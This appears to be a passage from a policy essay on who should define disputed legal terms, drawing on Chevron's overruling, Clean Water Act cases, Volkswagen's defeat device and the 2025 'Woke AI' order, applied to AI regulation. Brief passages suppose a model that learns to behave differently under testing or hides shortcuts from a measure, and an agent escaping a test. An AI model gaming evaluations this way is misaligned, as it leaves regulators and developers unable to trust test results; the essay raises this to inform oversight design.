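For forty years, under *Chevron*, Congress could leave words vague and expect an agency's definition to stand. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the Court said that every statute has a "single, best meaning". An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. The EPA's 1981 definition of "source" would have been less persuasive because it lacked that consistency, but the Court left the result of the *Chevron*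 case in place.

Congress can still give an agency the power to define a word, but it has to do so in the statute. One of the Court's examples is a law requiring companies to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard at a nuclear facility, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". A judge would check that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stayed within this power and reasoned properly, but would not replace its definition with a better one. Congress can also use a flexible word such as "appropriate", which leaves the agency some discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* suggests that courts may now find such delegations more readily, which would make the change smaller.

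If Congress required developers to report every "loss of control" over a model and added nothing else, a judge would therefore finally decide whether an agent that escaped a test for ten minutes counts. Adding "as defined by the agency in regulations" would give the agency most of that decision. The agency could then update the definition to cover new kinds of incident, but the next administration could also rewrite it.

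### Fifty years of "waters"

The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects "navigable waters", which it defines as "the waters of the United States". The second phrase is also unclear, and the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which apply the Act, have been trying to define it ever since. A landowner who fills in a covered wetland without a permit faces heavy penalties.

In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), the Supreme Court produced two tests and no majority for either. Four justices would have covered only "relatively permanent" bodies of water and wetlands with a continuous surface connection to them. Justice Kennedy, writing alone, would have covered any wetland with a "significant nexus" to navigable waters, meaning a significant effect on their chemical, physical or biological condition. The agencies decided to cover waters that met either test.

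The Congressional Research Service's *Waters of the United States (WOTUS)* (2025) traces how the definition then changed. The Obama administration wrote a new definition in 2015 that many critics thought too broad. The Trump administration repealed it and wrote a narrower one in 2020, which a federal judge threw out in 2021. The Biden administration published a third in January 2023. Four months later, in *Sackett v. EPA*, the Supreme Court adopted the "relatively permanent" test and rejected the "significant nexus" test, so the agencies had to amend the rule. Because of continuing lawsuits, the amended rule applies in 24 states, while the other 26 use regulations from the 1980s, read in light of *Sackett*.

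Michael and Chantell Sackett had started filling in a lot near an Idaho lake to build a house. In 2007 the EPA ordered them to restore the site and threatened penalties of more than $40,000 a day. They didn't learn until 2023 that the Clean Water Act didn't cover their land. The uncertainty also hurt environmental groups, because a wetland filled during a dispute over a definition is hard to restore.

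*Sackett* left "relatively permanent" undefined. In November 2025 the agencies proposed to cover water that stands or flows all year or at least throughout the wet season. Officials had promised that this proposal would be the "final word", according to E&E News' *EPA heads back to the drafting board on WOTUS rule*, but it drew about 220,000 comments. In September 2026 the agencies offered an alternative, EPA's *Updated Definition of "Waters of the United States"* (2026), which would cover only "perennial" water, present every day of the year in ordinary conditions, while allowing one predictable dry period of up to 30 consecutive days. The table applies three of the tests to streams in a place with wet winters.

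| The stream | Older guidance: flows at least seasonally, typically three months | 2025 proposal: flows at least all wet season | 2026 alternative: perennial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dries up for 30 days every August | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dries up for 10 days every July and 10 every September | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Flows all winter and is dry all summer | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
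| Flows only for a few hours after rain | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the 2026 alternative, a stream dry for 20 days a year can lose protection while one dry for 30 keeps it. The agencies chose 30 days because a predictable dry spell might last about a month, and because landowners and officials could apply the number easily. But commenters complained that a similar threshold could require daily monitoring to tell whether a stream flowed for 289 days or 290.

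The number doesn't remove the need for judgment either. A stream that dries up in a drought or another "anomalous" dry spell stays protected however long it is dry. A developer's hydrologist can call a 45-day dry spell normal for the area, while a conservation group's hydrologist can call it anomalous. As summers get hotter, a dry spell of that length might also stop being anomalous.

### San Francisco and duties stated as outcomes

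San Francisco's sewers carry rainwater as well as sewage and can overflow into the ocean in heavy storms. The city's discharge permit included specific requirements but also forbade any discharge that would "cause or contribute to" a violation of water quality standards. The city objected that this didn't tell it what it had to do, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court agreed, 5–4. Dickinson Wright's *Supreme Court Limits EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits* explains that the ruling bars "end-result" requirements, which hold a discharger responsible for the condition of the water it discharges into without specifying what it must do.

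Justice Alito's majority opinion relied on several features of the Clean Water Act. The Act authorises "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards, and Alito read "limitation" as something the EPA imposes on the discharger, not a goal the discharger must work out how to meet. In 1972, Congress had also moved away from an older system that started with polluted water and worked back to the polluter. The Act protects dischargers who comply with their permits, and Alito thought this protection would be worth little if a city that "punctiliously follows every specific requirement" could still face "crushing penalties", as the Daily Journal quotes him. The Act also provides no way to divide the blame among several dischargers who share a bay.

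Justice Barrett, dissenting with the Court's three liberals, thought the majority had misread the ordinary word "limitation". In a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, she wrote that limitations commonly state a result and leave people to work out how to achieve it. A boss can limit travel spending to $5,000, for instance, without choosing the hotels. The dissent is more convincing about the word's ordinary meaning, but the majority's point about shared water is harder to answer, because a city doesn't control the ocean the way a traveller controls a travel budget.

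The ruling also makes regulators do more work. The law firm Jones Day (2025) expects dischargers to get fairer notice of what the law requires, but says permits may take longer to issue. It notes that about a third of permit renewals were already overdue.

A developer might use the same reasoning against a law that only made it responsible for "preventing catastrophic harm". It could follow every published safety practice and still face penalties after an accident to which a user, a cloud provider and a rival's model had all contributed. But the EPA can still regulate outcomes by setting numerical limits on what comes out of a discharger's pipe. A cap on invented court decisions per 1,000 answers would resemble those limits, because the developer can measure and change its own model's output. A duty to keep invented decisions out of a state's courts would be closer to the condition San Francisco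 defeated, since lawyers and other developers also affect the result.

The Court was interpreting one provision of one statute, so the ruling doesn't stop a legislature from imposing a duty to achieve an outcome. Product liability law already makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods without prescribing how to build safe ones. A legislature that wants an AI law to work this way should say so explicitly and specify how to divide responsibility when several companies contribute to the harm.

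### What counts as a defeat device

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, the EPA must certify that the model meets emission limits. The main evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. A carmaker that knows the pattern could design a car to run cleanly only during the test. The EPA therefore bans "defeat devices", and its definition has two layers.

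The first layer is the "auxiliary emission control device". The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines this as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear "or any other parameter" in order to change how the emission controls work. Such devices are legal and common. The second layer picks out the illegal ones. Under the eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, which covers heavy vehicles and closely matches the definition for cars, a defeat device is an auxiliary device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The main exceptions apply if:

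- the official test substantially includes those conditions, so the test result already reflects the extra pollution;
- the vehicle needs the device to protect it from damage or an accident;
- the device does no more than is needed to start the engine.

An enforcer doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat, or that the device can detect a test. In 1998 seven truck-engine makers agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties, over software that changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving. This saved fuel but increased pollution. The software didn't have to detect the official test, because the test included little driving of that kind. The makers denied breaking the law.

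The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 89.107-96 Defeat devices* (1996), a rule for off-road engines, first defines a defeat device as one that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and weakens the emission controls. Under that definition alone, a manufacturer could have argued that its software sensed the test itself, not operation outside it. The rule prevents this argument by also covering any auxiliary device that weakens the controls in normal use.

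### The duty to list every device

The second safeguard is disclosure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a manufacturer's application had to include a detailed description of every auxiliary device and a detailed justification of each one that made the emission controls less effective. The EPA could reject the justification and refuse the certificate. The manufacturer had to list legal devices too, so it couldn't privately decide that a device was harmless and leave it out.

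Volkswagen already knew about this duty, having paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a complaint that it hadn't told the EPA about temperature-sensing switches in some of its 1973 cars.

The EPA also reserved the right to run tests that manufacturers couldn't predict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1809–12 Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) let the agency investigate a suspected device using any driving pattern that might reasonably occur in normal use. For heavy vehicles that the EPA selects for investigation, the current rule in the eCFR requires the manufacturer to show that its design has no defeat device.

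### How Volkswagen was caught

Volkswagen still sold diesel cars with a defeat device in the United States from the 2009 model year to 2015. The car's software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully when these matched the official test, in which nobody turns the wheel, and cut them back on the road.

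In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of nitrogen oxide emissions from three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the limit was 0.07 grams per mile. The researchers fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. They also tested the Volkswagens in a California laboratory.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road | Road emissions in grams per mile |
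|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit | About 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 0.4 to 1.4 |

The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the results on the equipment or on diesel engines in general. Over 10,000 miles, a Jetta would emit 700 grams of nitrogen oxides at the limit and 24.5 kilograms at 35 times the limit.

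The researchers hadn't shown why the cars polluted. Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. The company could not explain the results, and in the summer of 2015 the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it did. Volkswagen admitted installing the defeat device that September. The refusal worked because the EPA, like the FDA, can keep a product off the market.

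The definition and the listing duty gave the EPA two separate charges against Volkswagen. The first was that the company had installed a defeat device, which the EPA could establish from what the software did on the road. The second was that the cars didn't match Volkswagen's applications, which hadn't described the software, so the certificates didn't cover the cars and every sale was illegal. Even if Volkswagen had found an engineering excuse for the software, it would still have had to explain why the applications never listed it. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion for owners and environmental projects.

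Carmakers in Europe, where the definition is similar, relied more on the exception for protecting the engine. In some Volkswagen cars, part of the emission controls worked fully only between 15°C and 33°C, although much of Europe is below 15°C for much of the year. In July 2022 the EU's top court held that such a "thermal window" could be lawful only if it prevented immediate risks of engine damage serious enough to make driving dangerous. Even then, it would be unlawful if it operated for most of the year, a condition that kept the exception from permitting what the definition banned.

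Part of this system would carry over to AI. A law could ban any design feature that weakens a model's safeguards in normal use, and require developers to list every feature that changes them. That would cover a developer that switched off a safety filter at busy times to save computing power, or ran a stricter filter on testers' accounts. Enforcers could look for such features by using the product through ordinary accounts, as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on ordinary roads.

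But the definition depends on an "element of design", which in Volkswagen's case was software its engineers wrote. A model can learn to behave differently when a test resembles its training, or to hide shortcuts from a measure as Google's did, without anyone designing it to. The definition would have to cover learned behaviour, and the developer would need a duty to search for it, because it couldn't list behaviour it didn't know about.

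### "Recyclable" and the 60% line

Volkswagen had also advertised its cars as "clean diesel", and in 2016 the FTC sued it for deception. For most environmental claims the FTC relies on its Green Guides, which explain how it expects customers to understand words such as "recyclable" and "degradable". The Guides aren't binding, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case, but it is unlikely to act against a company that follows them.

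A company may call a product recyclable without qualification if recycling facilities for it are available to at least 60% of the consumers or communities where it is sold. Earlier editions of the FTC's Green Guides required only a "substantial majority", and the FTC added the number in 2012. Below 60%, the company has to qualify the claim, more strongly as access falls. If slightly fewer than 60% have access, the company can state on the label that the product may not be recyclable in the customer's area. If hardly anyone has access, it should state that the product is recyclable only in the few communities that have facilities for it.

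Suppose a company sells yoghurt pots in two states. In one, 80% of 10 million people can recycle them, and in the other, 30% of 5 million can. Overall, 63% of people (9.5 million of 15 million) have access to recycling, so the company can print "recyclable" on every pot, though most customers in the second state can't recycle theirs. The figure also measures access rather than use, so it stays at 63% even if people with access throw away half their pots.

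The FTC could write a similar guide for AI. For example, before a developer could call a legal chatbot "accurate" without qualification, the guide might require that at least 99% of the chatbot's answers to a published set of questions cite only real cases. A developer whose chatbot scored 97% would have to print that figure beside the claim, and one whose chatbot scored 80% would have to warn customers to check every citation. The FTC would first need evidence of what customers take "accurate" to mean. In 2012 it gave no guidance on "sustainable", partly because it lacked a sufficient basis for deciding how consumers understood the word.

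## Should a developer be held to its own definition?

Texas let Pieces define its own hallucination rate, California lets large developers write their own danger thresholds, and the SEC lets a fund decide what "sustainable" means, within the limits of plain English. The argument for treating AI developers this way in general has four premises:

1. A developer knows its own system better than any regulator does.
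2. Once the developer records a definition, outsiders can check its statements against it.
3. An authority can punish the developer for departing from the definition.
4. A developer can improve a definition in weeks, while a legislature may need years.

The conclusion is that the law should require developers to define their disputed terms and should then hold them to those definitions. Each premise has critics, and much of their evidence comes from industries where companies have been held to their own definitions for decades.

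### Knowledge without motive

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) examine laws that make companies write their own safety plans. They expect such laws to work best where companies differ greatly and the government can't easily measure results. Food processing fits both conditions. Under rules the United States introduced in the late 1990s, each meat plant must list its hazards, find the points in production where it can control them, and set its own limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature.

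One objection is that a company may leave out hazards it knows about. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a plant gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially one that is expensive to fix. Yet those are the hazards for which the government most needs the plant's expertise. Similarly, a developer that knows its model invents drug doses could define "hallucination" to cover only invented citations.

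The plans may still have worked. After the rules took effect, the share of samples containing Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Something else may have caused part of the fall, since this is only a before-and-after comparison. The department also set limits for Salmonella and did its own testing, so each plant chose how to control contamination but not how much was allowed.

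A regulator could divide the work the same way for AI, letting developers choose their safeguards and running one common test on the results. But in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they counted bacteria already in the meat when it arrived. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model could similarly object that a test counts flaws already in the model. Regulators also can't measure the risk of catastrophe by sampling, as inspectors do with chicken, so the developer's knowledge matters more for that risk.

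### Keeping to the letter

In 1991 the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan used the term "creative compliance" for obeying the words of a law while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) gives an example from British accounting. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. By law, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board.

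Company A could therefore take half of B's shares and give its bank the other half. Each would appoint two directors, but A's directors would have two votes each and the bank's only one. A would control four of the six votes, yet B's debts would stay out of A's accounts. An auditor could check both parts of the definition and find nothing wrong.

Those companies had to search for a loophole in Parliament's definition, but a developer that writes its own definition can deliberately include one.

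One reply is to demand broader definitions. Parliament tried this in 1989, when it changed the test to whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up 50–50 joint ventures in which each partner claimed that neither was in control.

When a developer relies on its own definition, consumer law still lets an enforcer ask what a reasonable customer understood. SB 53 gives California's attorney general less help if the developer's threshold is clear and faithfully followed but far too lax.

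### Judges who take the company's word

An authority can punish a departure from a definition only if it can recognise one, and a court may not check closely. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers without defining "discriminate". Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law takes its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

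Judges deferred most when a case depended on features of the employer that they couldn't observe directly. This is a concern for terms like "alignment", because a judge who can't tell how a model will behave may be tempted to treat a published constitution and a safety committee as proof that the developer took care.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures uncritically. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so a bias towards business probably doesn't explain it. But this doesn't prove that deference decided the cases. Some employers with good procedures may have discriminated less, and a judge who already favoured the employer may have mentioned its procedures as an extra reason. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response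 to Edelman's later book, examines what conditions might make such structures effective, which is what a court should ask about a developer's safety framework.

A court or regulator can ask for evidence that a definition works, for example by having outside experts reclassify a sample of complaints, as the FDA did with antidepressant side effects. Evaluating that evidence takes skilled staff. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but according to Coglianese and Lazer, they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan, and an AI developer may rewrite its framework several times in that period.

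The legal scholar Krawiec makes a related criticism of arrangements in which regulators and companies work out a law's meaning together. Krawiec argues that supporters of these arrangements underestimate how opportunistically the parties with the most at stake behave after the law has passed, while others implement and enforce it.

### Improving a definition, or loosening it

Anthropic put three versions of its scaling policy into effect in little more than two months of 2026. No legislature could match that speed, and an early definition of a new danger will usually need correcting. But a developer can weaken a definition as quickly as it can improve it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. For example, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified a condition or added one.

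The law can let developers revise their definitions almost as quickly, and remove much of the temptation to loosen them for better results, by requiring them to report under both the old and new definitions for a time. Suppose a developer stops counting every invented citation and starts counting only invented court decisions, and its rate falls from 3% to 1%. If it has to publish both figures for a year, customers can see that the fall comes from the new definition. For safety thresholds, a legislature could let a looser definition apply only to models the developer starts testing after publishing that definition.

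### Teaching companies to be vague

An enforcer can disprove a specific claim, such as "fewer than 1 in 100 answers cites a case that doesn't exist", much more easily than a vague one, such as "industry-leading accuracy". A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against publishing numbers at all.

Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem with voluntary safety plans. In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 on average. The regulator then announces that it will enforce whatever plans companies choose to make. Now there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal something useful only to the public, which the regulator will make the company carry out at a cost of $2 million. The expected value becomes

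$$0.1 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.1 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = -\$100{,}000$$

and the company doesn't do the study. Even if it does, it has a reason to hide what it found.

One suggested remedy is to require developers to make plans as well as follow them. SB 53 does this for catastrophic risk by requiring large developers to publish thresholds. But a developer required to write a definition may still write a vague one.

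A legislature could also discourage developers from leaving terms vague. American courts generally read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Similarly, a legislature could let enforcers hold a developer that leaves "hallucination" undefined to the broadest meaning a reasonable customer might give the word. Developers would then have a reason to prominently publish a narrower definition. The penalty for missing a published figure could also be lower if the developer found the error itself and corrected it quickly.

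Massachusetts went further. Its law on toxic chemicals required companies to write plans for using less of them but didn't penalize companies that failed to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But using fewer chemicals often saves money, while a developer loses money if it delays a profitable model because it has reached its own danger threshold. The developer will therefore probably need a penalty to make it apply that threshold honestly.

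### When the government defines the word

The main alternative is for a regulator to write one definition that every company must use. A hospital could then compare two developers' hallucination rates directly. No developer could write the definition to its own advantage, and a small company wouldn't need lawyers to draft one. The drawback is that everyone would depend on the judgment of whoever writes the definition.

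President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if developers built them according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

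Supporters of the order can point to real failures. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, and people can object to such errors without a political motive. The government is also acting as a customer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage in which the order urges restraint in regulating models that companies sell privately, but forbids the government to buy ones that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Developers can still sell models that don't meet this standard to other customers.

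The definition of neutrality is nevertheless political, because its only example of a dogma is DEI, which the president's opponents tend to defend. The order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI in AI. If a federal personnel officer asks a chatbot whether unconscious bias affects hiring, a truth-seeking model should summarise the research and explain where it is disputed, but an official could call that summary dogma. A later president could keep the definition and replace DEI with an idea that this president's supporters defend.

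The developer's intention matters too. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarises developers' duty as not to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments. A slant that a model picked up from its training data might not breach that duty, even if users couldn't tell it from a deliberate one.

In December 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires them to put terms on both principles into new contracts for these models. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must identify which of the transparency terms are material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Federal News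 Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that agencies should demand only enough documentation to judge compliance, not model weights.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its contracting officers in May of that year.

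The government supplied a conceptual definition but still left much of the measuring to vendors, who were again writing their own operational definitions. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. One vendor might count how often its model refuses to praise politicians from each party, while another asks readers to rate the slant of its answers about tax. Both could report low bias, but an agency couldn't compare the results.

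A regulator with no political aim can also choose a poor definition. Li and colleagues find that data-protection authorities in Britain, Belgium and Sweden all focus on accuracy when they deal with hallucination. A model could do well on accuracy while presenting one side of a live scientific dispute as the consensus. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, observe that laws define "artificial intelligence" in very different ways, and that legislators deliberately keep the term vague so that the laws still apply as the technology changes. A vague definition loses much of the comparability that makes a common definition attractive.

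### Engineers and open standards

Technical standards bodies can provide a common definition, so politicians don't have to write one. Their committees include engineers who understand the tests, and rival companies have good reason to object when one of them proposes a method that flatters its own product. In the mid-2000s SAE, the American automotive engineers' society, tightened its test of engine power. Toyota then cut the rating of one unchanged Camry engine from 210 horsepower to 190.

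Horsepower, however, had been around for two centuries. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Industry also tends to dominate standards committees because companies can pay employees to attend for years, while a patients' group may struggle to send anyone. Some standards avoid the disputed question. ISO 14001, for example, lets a company show that it has a system for managing its effects on the environment, but doesn't limit how much the company pollutes.

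The remaining option is to leave the term open and judge each case by the rule's purpose. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, sets out the case for this using British financial regulation. Broad principles last longer in a changing market, let companies find new ways to comply, and make it harder to escape on a technicality. But they give companies little notice of what enforcers will accept, so companies may become overcautious, and a regulator may in effect make up the rule afterwards. Black thinks the approach needs trust on both sides, predictable enforcement and restraint in litigation. Such restraint would be hard to arrange in the United States.

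McBarnet adds that enforcers can be reluctant to use broad powers. A British accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts to write. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used it once, against a small company. McBarnet suggests that regulators feared losing in court, and that an untested power may deter companies better than one a judge has narrowed. But the deterrent weakens if regulators never use the power.

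### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether outsiders can easily measure the result. Where they can, the case for a common definition is strong and the developer's inside knowledge matters less. A regulator could test this by giving two teams of reviewers the same 1,000 legal answers and the same definition of an invented citation. If their counts nearly match, the regulator has a usable common measure. If it ran the same test with "loss of control", the teams might disagree about many cases, and a developer's own threshold could be the best available for now.

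People also disagree about how closely anyone will examine a company's own definition. Edelman's evidence suggests that courts will gradually stop examining such definitions, but it comes from employment cases in which the employer's structures were only one factor. Court opinions about AI will be a more direct test, because researchers can record whether judges asked if a safety framework worked or only whether the developer had one.

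Whether penalties lead developers to write vaguer commitments is also an open question. SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect, and someone could grade the same companies again, paying most attention to numerical limits and promises to pause. If those became rarer at companies that SB 53 covers but not at the others, the fear that enforcement encourages vagueness would look justified. The result would be suggestive at best, because the sample is only twelve companies and European rules are changing at the same time.

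No experiment will settle who should be trusted to write the definitions. Someone who expects the next administration to rewrite "neutrality" for its own ends may prefer several self-serving private definitions to one official one, since customers can choose among them. But a model can also harm people who never chose to use it, which is a reason to want official definitions for catastrophic risk even from a government one distrusts.
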